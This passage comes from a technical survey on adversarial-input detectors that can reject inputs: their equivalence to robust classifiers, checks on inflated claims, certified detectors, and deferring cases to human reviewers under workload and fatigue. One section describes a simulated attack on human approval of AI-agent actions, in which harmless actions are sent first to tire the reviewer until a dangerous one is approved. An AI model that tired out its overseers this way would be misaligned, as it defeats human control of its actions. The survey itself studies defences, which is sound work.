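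Two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10 illustrate this. Defence A is an ordinary classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Defence B can also reject inputs, and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. In 2022 the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted A immediately. The claim for B is equivalent apart from computing time, although it sounds more modest.

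### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a system with a reject option is robust on a clean image x. It labels x correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. An attacker now changes x by at most ε/2, which gives the image x̂. The new classifier sees only x̂ and works as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
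3. If there is no such image, guess.

An answer from the first step must be correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the second step finds an image x′, the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x, where the system accepts nothing but the correct label. The search can't come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The classifier doesn't need to know which image is x, since any accepted image will do.

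The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the original system is robust at ε. Its accuracy on clean images is at least as high as the original system's, because it repeats every answer that system gives.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, with clean images as the valid messages and the attacker's changes as noise. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one bit of 000, the nearest valid message is still 000. If it flips two, the receiver might get 011 and can tell that it is invalid, but the nearest valid message is now 111. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one.

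Detection has some advantage over classification. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, when pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier that must answer can then be right for only one class of original picture, whereas a detector can reject the grey input.

Proofs about what classifiers can't do also apply to detectors. For some tasks, every classifier that is accurate on clean inputs must fail on at least a share β of inputs at a budget of ε. Every equally accurate detector must then fail on at least β of them at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

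### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector labels the image x̂ and then searches the images within ε/2 of it for one with a different label. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise returns the label of x̂.

Suppose this detector accepted a wrong label for an x̂ within ε of the clean image x. The classifier would then give that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector can't accept a wrong label for x̂.

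Unlike the first construction, this one loses accuracy on clean images. The detector labels a clean image correctly only if the classifier gives the correct label to everything within ε/2 of it, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at that radius. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the top CIFAR-10 entry is right on 93.7% of clean images and on 73.7% under attack at 8/255. If these figures are accurate, a detector built from this classifier would be robust on 73.7% of images at 16/255. It would also reject correctly classified images amounting to 20% of all clean images. Chen and colleagues' method, consistent-prediction rejection, is similar, but it replaces the exhaustive search with ten quick steps and avoids most of these rejections by using a much smaller radius.

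The factor of two also depends on rejections of altered images being free. Chen and colleagues proved a more general bound for two classes. If rejecting any change up to a fraction α of the budget counts as a mistake, their bound requires a classifier that withstands changes of up to

(1 + α) · ε/2

For changes of up to 8/255, the bound is 4/255 if no rejection counts as a mistake. It rises to 5/255 if rejecting an input changed by up to 2/255 counts as a mistake. If every rejection counts, the bound is 8/255 and the option to reject gives no advantage. No better bound holds in general.

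### A test of whether a claim is plausible

Tramèr's theorem shows how to build a robust classifier from a detector. This is more informative than showing only that a robust classifier exists, since human vision is usually taken as proof that one is possible. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, but it needs a great deal of computation to classify each input. In 2022 nobody knew how to turn extra computation of this kind into robustness, and the evidence suggested that the limiting factor was data. Adversarial training, for instance, could already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but did much worse on new ones. If a detector's published results imply a classifier far better than any known, then either its designers have made a breakthrough without realizing it or their evaluation is wrong.

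Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers gave only error rates, which he converted with a cautious bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean images)

A detector by Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 20% on CIFAR-10 and missed 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0. It used a classifier with a 5% error rate. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives the combined system a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best known classifier had 10% robust accuracy at that budget.

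The table shows seven of the claims. Each implies that a classifier exists with the claimed accuracy at half the budget. The last column gives the best accuracy researchers had achieved at that smaller budget.

| Detector | Data and budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
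| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Disagreement under dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

If the detector by Miller and colleagues (first row) really achieved 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, then the three-step construction would correctly label 75% of images under any change up to 1.45. The best classifier achieved 30% at that distance, so it is much more likely that the attacks in the original evaluation were too weak.

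Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of the twelve, but three exceeded it by seven percentage points or less. At the other extreme, Raghuram and colleagues also reported results on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8.

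The main reason for the inflated claims is that most of the papers tried only fixed attacks, and several of these detectors have failed against adaptive ones. The test doesn't require an attack, so it is an easy first check on a new detector. Passing it doesn't show that a claim is correct, however, because a modest claim can also be wrong. Consistent-prediction rejection passes comfortably, since its 57% at 8/255 implies only 57% at 4/255. The test also can't be applied to a paper that reports only an AUC.

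### Have better classifiers changed the comparison?

A claim that looked impossible in 2022 could look ordinary now if classifiers had improved enough, and they have improved, but not recently. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench at 8/255 was still a 2024 model trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked the same model first in June, and *VanillaBench* (2026), published in July, counted 98 classifiers in this category, none newer than 2024.

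Three of the suspicious CIFAR-10 claims use L-infinity distance, and all three remain out of reach:

- One implies 96% robust accuracy at 2/255. No classifier on the leaderboard reaches 96% even on clean images, where the highest figure is 95.2%.
- The other two imply 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255. A classifier can't do better against a larger budget than against a smaller one, and the best result at 8/255 is 73.7%.

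The leaderboard doesn't settle the case of 75% at an L2 distance of 1.45, because its L2 category uses a budget of only 0.5.

### Detectors with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can produce an accepted wrong answer, so its robustness doesn't depend on how hard anyone has tried to attack it. Wong and Kolter (2017) pointed out in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* that a certified classifier can also serve as a detector. The system tries to prove that no change within the budget would alter the incoming image's label, and flags the image if the proof fails. This catches every adversarial example but also flags some clean images. It is essentially the classifier-to-detector construction, with a quick proof instead of an impractically long search.

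Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, added an "abstain" class to the network so that it could reject inputs. They prove robustness using interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each neuron can take when the attacker may change the image by up to ε. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The output is normally 0.8 and can change by at most 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every logit. These ranges include everything the attacker can achieve, but they usually also include combinations that no real image produces, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists.

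An ordinary certificate requires the correct class to beat every other class throughout these ranges. With an abstain class, it is enough that for every wrong class k,

min over z of max( z_correct − z_k , z_abstain − z_k ) ≥ 0

where z stands for the logits the attacker can reach. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, the "cat" logit could be anywhere from 1 to 5 and the "dog" logit from 0 to 2.5. These ranges don't rule out "dog" winning. But if the abstain logit always stays between 3 and 4, "dog" can never come first, and the worst the attacker can get is a rejection. Training rewards correct answers on clean images and, on altered ones, either correct answers or abstention. Changing the weights of these aims trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy.

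Tramèr compared these certified detectors with certified classifiers at half the budget, on CIFAR-10:

| Detector's budget | Certified robust accuracy with detection | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures are almost exactly what we would expect from the theorem, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because extra computation clearly helps with certification. Given unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget, so it would not be surprising if an inefficient certified classifier scored better. Still, the table shows that in practice a reject option raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 33% to 37%.

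Neither system is close to useful. Sheikholeslami and colleagues report error rates on clean images of 55.6% at the smaller budget and 66.4% at the larger one, so their detector correctly classifies fewer than half of clean images at either budget.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, improved the method by using several abstain classes. One class may not capture every kind of altered image, and merging several into one requires an extra layer, which loosens the ranges. When the researchers simply increased the number of abstain classes to ten, several caught the same images and the network did worse than with one. Adding a penalty for unused classes fixed this, and they report gains in certified accuracy of more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST over a single abstain class.

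### What the theorem leaves out

The most obvious gap between the theorem and practice is computing time. Even if the search in the second step tried only three settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it would have to check about 10^1465 combinations. Practical detectors could therefore still be much better than practical classifiers. The plausibility test also assumes that computation alone doesn't produce robustness, which Tramèr supports with evidence but doesn't prove.

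In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared detecting an attack with mitigating it, which means producing a good output despite the attack. They assumed that both attacker and defender have limited computing resources. They found detection and mitigation equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, where one input has many acceptable outputs, they constructed an example in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, given certain cryptographic assumptions.

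The October 2026 revision of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. The slow classifier in Tramèr's theorem uses computation at the same stage. The result makes it harder to argue that such computation could never help, but the proof again relies on cryptographic assumptions and a generative task, so it isn't evidence that the twelve image detectors work.

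The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. An adversarial patch alters one connected area of an image by any amount, and its size, measured as the number of pixels it covers, does not obey that inequality. Suppose one patch covers a 5 × 5 square in the top left corner of a 32 × 32 image and another covers a 5 × 5 square in the bottom right. Each changes 25 pixels, but a single square patch covering both areas would need all 1,024. Two small changes can therefore combine into one much larger than their sum, so the argument that x′ is still within the budget fails.

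The theorem concerns only the worst change an attacker can make within the budget. Many real attackers may not know that there is a detector, or may lack the skill to evade it. A detector can be very good at catching these weaker attackers even if no robust classifier exists. Tramèr treated results against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case, so the survey refutes the claim that the detectors it covers are robust, but they may still catch the attacks tested in their papers.

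The theorem applies only to systems that evaluate each input separately, so it does not cover detectors that compare an input with earlier queries or with the rest of a batch.

### When abstaining provably helps

Several theorems show a much larger benefit from abstaining. Each changes what the attacker can do or what the defender knows.

Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues studied an attacker who can move an image's features only within a small subspace chosen at random. As Chen and colleagues summarise the result, a classifier that can't abstain is provably vulnerable to this attacker, while one that can abstain is able to withstand the attack. One such classifier finds the nearest training example and abstains if it is too far away. Intuitively, a classifier that must always answer divides the whole feature space among the classes, so a long enough move will probably reach a wrong one.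 If the classifier answers only close to its training examples, a random direction will usually miss the areas where it could answer wrongly, though an attacker who can choose the direction can aim for them.

In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues gave the defender more information by letting it see all the unlabelled test inputs before answering any of them. The attacker can replace test inputs with anything, without a perturbation budget. The defender can look for inputs on which the training data don't settle the answer, and abstain on those. The guarantee assumes that some rule in a sufficiently simple family labels everything correctly.

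The method has done badly in practice. When Palumbo and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy reached only 14.5%, with a setting under which it never rejected any input. Under other settings, its accuracy was close to zero.

Palumbo and colleagues returned to attacks of limited size and combined access to the test inputs with Tramèr's method for turning a classifier into a detector, using a rejection radius of ε/3. If the classes are far enough apart for some classifier to withstand changes of 2ε, their guarantee covers attacks of up to 3ε, compared with ε for a method that uses the test inputs but can't reject any. In theory, the combination also needs less training data than rejection alone. Its error bound grows in proportion to the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of rules can label in every possible way, whereas the bound for rejection alone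 grows exponentially. However, the procedure may not find a suitable classifier, in which case there is no guarantee.

Their experiments suggest that rejection contributed more than training on the test inputs did. Removing that training lowered the full system's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 73.9% to 72.5%, while removing rejection lowered it to 51.6%. An adversarially trained classifier with rejection had a robust accuracy of 63.4% when the attacker could examine it directly. Much of the difference between 63.4% and 72.5% is probably because the full system trains a new classifier after the attack, so the attacker can't examine it and has to develop the attack against imitations.

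Abstaining can also help a system that learns as it goes. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects and extends 2023 work on this problem by Surbhi Goel and colleagues. Inputs arrive one at a time. Ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can insert any number of others at any point. The learner answers or abstains on each input and then receives the correct label, but it never finds out which inputs the attacker inserted. Every wrong answer counts as an error, and so does abstaining on an ordinary input, but abstaining on an inserted input does not.

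Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, above which every number is "positive". If it must always answer, it has to guess whenever the attacker picks a number between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive, and the attacker can keep picking such numbers. A learner that abstains throughout this gap never makes a mistake, and every label it receives there makes the gap smaller. After t ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one falls in the gap is at most 2/(t + 1). Over 1,000 ordinary inputs, this adds up to at most about 14 abstentions on average, however many numbers the attacker inserts.

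Heinzler also proves guarantees for thresholds when the labels are noisy, which is harder because any single label may be wrong. Both versions assume that the attacker can't falsify the labels and that a label arrives after every input. For a classifier in use, somebody would have to establish the right answer in every case, including those the system answered automatically.

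## Which cases should go to a human reviewer, and how many can be reviewed?

A case should go to a human reviewer when the reviewer is more likely than the model to get it right and the improvement justifies the reviewer's time. When attacks are rare, nearly all the cases that current detectors send to reviewers are harmless, and a busy system can need hundreds of people to read them. The number of cases people can review carefully therefore limits how many attacks the system can catch.

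### When the reviewer can be wrong too

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the fixed penalty in Chow's rule with the reviewer's own expected error, to which they allow an extra cost for the review itself. The system then defers an input x if

1 − p(x) > (1 − q(x)) + c(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model's label is correct, q(x) is the probability that the reviewer's label would be correct, and c(x) is the cost of the review as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If the reviewer never errs and every review costs the same, this reduces to Chow's rule.

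Suppose the model is 80% likely to be right, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and a review adds a penalty of 0.05. If the reviewer gets 90% of such cases right, deferring has an expected penalty of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Letting the model answer has an expected penalty of 0.20, so the system should defer. If the reviewer gets only 82% right, the expected penalty for deferring rises to 0.23, and the model should answer. Chow's rule with c = 0.05 would defer in both cases.

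The reviewer's accuracy depends on the case. A reviewer may have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history, so deferral can be worthwhile even when the model is fairly confident. But an ambiguous input may be as unclear to a person as to the model, in which case review does not improve the decision.

An attacker can defeat this rule, like Chow's, by raising the model's confidence. For the rule to work under attack, p(x) must account for the chance that someone has tampered with the input. A detector can help estimate that chance, but the estimate also depends on how common attacks are.

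### Learning when to defer

Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) exactly, so Mozannar and Sontag train a network to make the decision. The training data contain each input's correct label and the answer a reviewer gave. The network has its usual output for each class and one more for "defer", and it chooses whichever has the highest probability. Training minimises

−log P(correct label) − [reviewer was right] · log P(defer)

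where the bracket is 1 if the reviewer's answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes the network towards the correct label. The second pushes it towards deferring, but only on inputs that the reviewer got right.

If a picture has a 60% chance of being a cat and the reviewer would label it correctly 90% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6/1.9, or 32%, and "defer" 0.9/1.9, or 47%, so the network defers. If the reviewer were right only half the time, "cat" would get 40% and "defer" 33%, and the network would answer. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a network that minimizes this average loss always makes the same choice as the deferral rule with free reviews. A more general version of the loss can include a price for each review.

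They tested the method on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with a simulated reviewer, whose answers they drew from real crowdworkers' labels. The reviewer was right 95.2% of the time. The complete system was right on 96.3% of images, compared with 95.1% for an older method that estimates the model's and the reviewer's accuracy separately and picks whichever is higher. However, the new system deferred 48% of the images to the reviewer, and the older one only 21%. Neither method accounted for the cost of reviews, and an operator paying for them might well prefer the older one.

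Training the classifier and the deferral decision together lets the classifier concentrate on the cases it will keep. This helps most with simple models that can't learn everything. In a test with linear models on artificial data, it raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 points over training the two separately. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that the classifier then does worst on the cases it expects to pass on, which it must still answer if no reviewers are available. The objection is serious for a system under attack, because an attacker may be able to fill the review queue.

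Two-stage learning to defer avoids the problem by training the classifier first and then keeping it fixed. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate router that chooses between the classifier and several experts, who may be people or other models. The router scores each option for the input and sends the case to the one with the highest score. During training, the penalty for choosing an expert is that expert's error plus a consultation fee.

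Suppose the classifier's expected error on a scan is 0.20. A general radiologist has an expected error of 0.10 and a fee of 0.05, for a total of 0.15. A specialist has an expected error of 0.02 but a fee of 0.15, for a total of 0.17. The router should send the scan to the general radiologist, even though the specialist is more accurate.

### A million inputs a day

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and each review takes two minutes. The table shows the results at two detection thresholds. The detection rates, 39% and 21.5%, come from Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 2026 experiment with CIFAR-10 images and an attacker who knew about the detector. The other numbers used in the calculation are assumptions.

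| | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cases sent to review | about 50,000 | about 10,000 |
| Adversarial cases sent to review | 39 | 21 or 22 |
| Adversarial cases let through | 61 | 78 or 79 |
| Review time per day | about 1,670 hours | about 334 hours |
| Reviews per adversarial case | about 1,280 | about 470 |

At the looser threshold, 209 people would have to review cases for eight hours a day without a break, and 61 of the 100 attacks would still get through. At the stricter threshold, 42 people would be enough, but they would see only about a fifth of the attacks.

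Few cases in the queue are real attacks, mainly because attacks are rare. At the 5% threshold, less than 0.1% of rejected inputs are adversarial. If there were 10,000 attacks a day instead of 100, about one in 14 cases in the same detector's queue would be adversarial.

Even if the reviewers recognised every attack they saw, finding one would take an average of about 43 hours of work at the 5% threshold and 16 hours at the 1% threshold. Loosening the threshold from 1% to 5% finds 17 or 18 more attacks but takes about 1,330 more hours, or 76 hours for each extra attack. That might be reasonable for a system that controls access to a building, but it is hard to justify for one that sorts holiday photographs. Reviewing the clean cases in the queue has some value too, because the classifier will have got some of them wrong.

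The number of attacks reviewers see also depends on which attack is used. The detection rate for the L2 attack in the same experiment was 2.7%, so reviewers would do the same 1,670 hours of work and see about three of the 100 attacks.

A detector can catch nearly all adversarial inputs if its operator accepts enough false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports detection rates of at least 98.8% on ImageNet, with false-positive rates of up to 55%. In the example, a 55% rate would send about 550,000 clean cases to review each day, and reviewing them would take more than 18,000 hours. The paper assumes that the service already has a suitable fallback for the inputs it refuses, but human review could hardly be that fallback at this volume.

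### Choosing cases under a fixed budget

The operator should set the threshold according to how many cases the reviewers can handle. An organisation with 42 reviewers could use the 5% threshold and review a random fifth of the rejected cases, but the reviewers would see only about eight attacks a day. With the 1% threshold, they could review every rejected case and see 21 or 22 attacks a day for the same work. Ten reviewers who each handle 30 cases an hour for eight hours can review 2,400 cases a day, so the false-positive rate could be no higher than about 0.24%.

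Muric and Minton (2026) work out such thresholds for yes-or-no decisions in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. The classifier gives each case a probability of being a "yes". The system answers "no" below a lower threshold and "yes" above an upper one, and reviewers take the cases in between. The operator limits the number of reviews, and the method looks for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within that limit.

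If the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, the value of reviewing a case is

min(p, 1 − p)

which is the chance that the automatic answer would be wrong. A case with p = 0.5 has a value of 0.5, and one with p = 0.9 has a value of 0.1, so reviewers should start with the cases closest to 0.5. Other aims can require a different range. Muric and Minton also use the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds. The best range for F1 is often off-centre and depends on how common "yes" cases are.

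In simulations with 10,000 cases, the F1 score reached at most about 0.93 when people reviewed 20% of them. Further reviews helped less and less, because people had already reviewed the most doubtful cases. Muric and Minton then applied the method to a real system that decides whether two database records describe the same thing. The system reached an estimated F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. They had no correct answers for these records, so they calculated the score from the classifier's own probabilities.

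The method assumes that these probabilities are accurate and that reviewers never make mistakes. Muric and Minton advise operators to check the probabilities before setting thresholds, but a check on clean inputs doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate under attack. An image like the altered panda would be near the end of the queue because the classifier is confident about it. To catch attacks, the operator would have to rank cases by a detector's score, and that score would have to withstand an adaptive attack.

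#### Which reviewer gets the case

Reviewers differ in skill, but the best one can't review every case if there are too many cases. Alves and colleagues' system, DeCCaF, estimates each reviewer's chance of getting each case right. It then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the total expected loss from mistakes while keeping each reviewer within their case limit.

Assigning a batch together can give a much better result than choosing the best available person for each case in turn. Suppose Anna and Ben can each take one of two cases:

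| | Anna is right | Ben is right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 94% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

Assigning the cases in order gives case 1 to Anna and leaves case 2 to Ben, for 0.45 expected mistakes. Swapping the assignments reduces this to 0.16.

DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's answer for each past case, whereas some earlier methods need an answer from every reviewer. The operator can also change the limits each day without retraining. In tests on fraud alerts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. These tests used simulated teams of nine fraud analysts. DeCCaF also assumes that a reviewer's accuracy doesn't change with the number of cases they have already seen.

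### When more review makes a system less safe

Reviewers get tired, so their accuracy can fall well before they reach a formal limit. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine CIFAR-10 image labellers who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the two halves of a session. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. In the million-input example, each reviewer would have to read 240 inputs a day, at two minutes each.

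Sending more cases to a person can do harm if each review makes the next one less reliable. Turan (2026) studies this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using AI agents that run commands and edit files. A program called a guard lets an agent's routine actions through and pauses risky ones until a person approves them. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand and judged that 83 needed approval or should have been blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the guard sent actions that scored above a threshold to the reviewer.

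The actions and risk scores in this study are real, but the reviewer is simulated. After ℓ reviews, the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews before fatigue begins. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases, catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45, and catches only 20% after 65.

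Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the guard should escalate:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating almost everything gave the lowest loss when the reviewer was perfect and a missed action of the worst kind counted 50 times as much as a false alarm. This was no longer true with the simulated reviewer. Turan acknowledges that the change follows directly from the assumption about fatigue and that a study with real reviewers would have to confirm it.

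The percentages apply only to this set, since two thirds of its actions were dangerous and real traffic would contain a far smaller share. The harm also depends on the order of the cases, because routine cases that arrive earlier use up the reviewer's attention. Even the most tired reviewer in this model catches 20% of dangerous actions, while an action that the guard lets through is never caught. Escalating more cases would therefore never let more danger through if the cases could wait and the reviewer took the riskiest ones first.

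This gives an attacker a reason to send harmless-looking cases before a dangerous one. Turan simulated this attack with C = 25 and two escalation policies. A cautious guard escalated 88% of routine actions. After 50 had arrived, it had sent the reviewer 44 of them, and the reviewer then approved the dangerous action about 40% of the time. A guard that escalated only 26% kept the reviewer from tiring until about 100 routine actions had arrived. After 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy. The more selective guard therefore makes the attack take longer, provided that its higher threshold still catches the dangerous action.

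#### Adjusting to a tired reviewer

A system can account for the reviewer's fatigue by letting q(x) in the deferral rule change during the day. Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, counts the cases it has sent to the reviewer. It learns by trial and error which cases to defer, and training penalises it for deferring too many or too few. Because each deferral makes the reviewer less accurate on later cases, FALCON can defer fewer cases early to save the reviewer for later ones.

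FALCON was more accurate than the methods that ignore fatigue on all four image collections, whatever share of cases the classifier had to answer. But the fatigue was simulated and severe. On one collection, the reviewer's accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100%, and could eventually fall to between 40% and 50%. The simulated reviewer also could not recover during a session, even with a break.

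Mou and colleagues' system instead uses the reviewer's recent record. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session and receives the results of earlier reviews. In tests with three simulated reviewers, whose accuracy followed that of real people who had labelled CIFAR-10 images, the method improved the complete system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over ordinary learning to defer. Replaying those people's actual answers gave gains of 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement.

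Without the results of earlier reviews, the system lost at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from knowing when reviewers usually tire, so a simple timetable might do nearly as well. The earlier results helped more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern. But the system gets data on a reviewer's accuracy only from the cases it defers to them, so if it stops deferring because they are tired, it can't detect when they have recovered.

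Both systems could have a more serious problem under attack, because they leave more decisions to the classifier when the reviewer tires. An attacker who can tire the reviewer and fool the classifier would then face less human review when it is most needed. Neither paper tested this.

### Protecting the router

Altered inputs can also change who receives a case. An attacker might make a router send a case to someone poorly suited to it, or send one reviewer so many cases that some have to wait. Even if the classifier and the reviewers are as competent as before, the system makes more mistakes because the wrong one decides some of the cases.

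Montreuil and colleagues' defence, SARD, trains the router to make the same choice when someone alters the input slightly. The router scores the classifier and each expert. For each of them, SARD looks at how far its score is ahead of or behind the others, and searches within the perturbation budget for the alteration that changes these gaps most. Its training loss for choosing option j is

L(x, j) + ν · max ‖Δ(x′, j) − Δ(x, j)‖₂

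Here L is an ordinary routing loss, Δ(x, j) is the list of gaps between j's score and the other scores, x′ is any altered version of x within the budget, and ν sets the importance of stability. Training sums these losses over all options, giving an option more weight when the alternatives would be costly.

Suppose the scores are 3.0 for a radiologist, 2.0 for the classifier and 0.5 for a trainee. The radiologist leads the classifier by 1.0 and the trainee by 2.5. If the worst alteration changes these leads to −0.5 and 2.0, the classifier scores higher than the radiologist. The leads have changed by 1.5 and 0.5, so the penalty is ν · √(1.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.58ν. Training reduces this penalty by making the scores less sensitive to small changes.

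The table compares SARD with standard routers on three tasks. In the last two columns, the attacker tries to send cases to one particular expert, and the figures are for the target expert that gave the standard router its worst result.

| Task and measure | No attack: standard | No attack: SARD | General misrouting: standard | General misrouting: SARD | Misrouting to one expert: standard | Misrouting to one expert: SARD |
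|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, accuracy | 72.8% | 67.0% | 17.2% | 49.8% | 13.4% | 64.8% |
| House prices, error (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in photographs, precision score | 44.4 | 43.9 | 9.7 | 39.0 | 17.4 | 39.7 |

SARD kept most of its performance under attack, but its accuracy on unattacked inputs was almost six points lower on CIFAR-100 and slightly lower on the other two tasks. The experts were simulated or were neural networks, so the results don't measure how real reviewers respond to a change in their caseload.

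The main limitation is the assumption that an altered input affects only the router. Montreuil and colleagues calculate the cost of each option from the clean input, as if the classifier and the experts would give the same answers to the altered one. They argue that an operator can protect the classifier separately, but detectors exist because that protection is unreliable. An attacker could look for an input that the router leaves with the classifier and the classifier gets wrong.

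SARD also has a proof that a router which does well enough on a closely related training loss will choose well under attack, given enough data and a suitable model. The proof does not provide a certificate for individual inputs. The results report the quality of the final decisions but not how many cases each expert received. An accurate router can still overload its best reviewer, so the system would also need workload limits like DeCCaF's.

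### If people know when the system abstains

A rejection zone can affect whether people try to fool a system. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) analyses a game in which a decision-maker announces a classifier and the cases on which it will abstain. Each applicant then decides whether to alter what the classifier sees in order to get a "yes". Larger changes take more effort, and none of them affect whether the applicant really qualifies.

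They prove that the best abstention policy never leaves the decision-maker worse off than they would be without a reject option, which is almost true by definition because the decision-maker could choose never to abstain. They also show that, under mild conditions, a decision-maker who expects manipulation should abstain at least as much as one who faces honest applicants.

In their main example, applicants are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and those above 0 qualify. Suppose nobody finds it worthwhile to move by more than 1, and an abstention counts as 0.3 of a mistake. Without a reject option, every applicant between −1 and 0 moves up to 0 and gets a "yes". These unqualified applicants are a quarter of the total, so the average loss is 0.25.

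The best policy is to abstain on applicants between −1 and 1. An unqualified applicant would now have to reach 1, which is too far to be worthwhile. Those between −1 and 0 stay where they are, and the system abstains on them, for an average loss of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. However, the policy hurts honest people, because applicants between 0 and 1 now have to exaggerate to avoid abstention even though they qualify.

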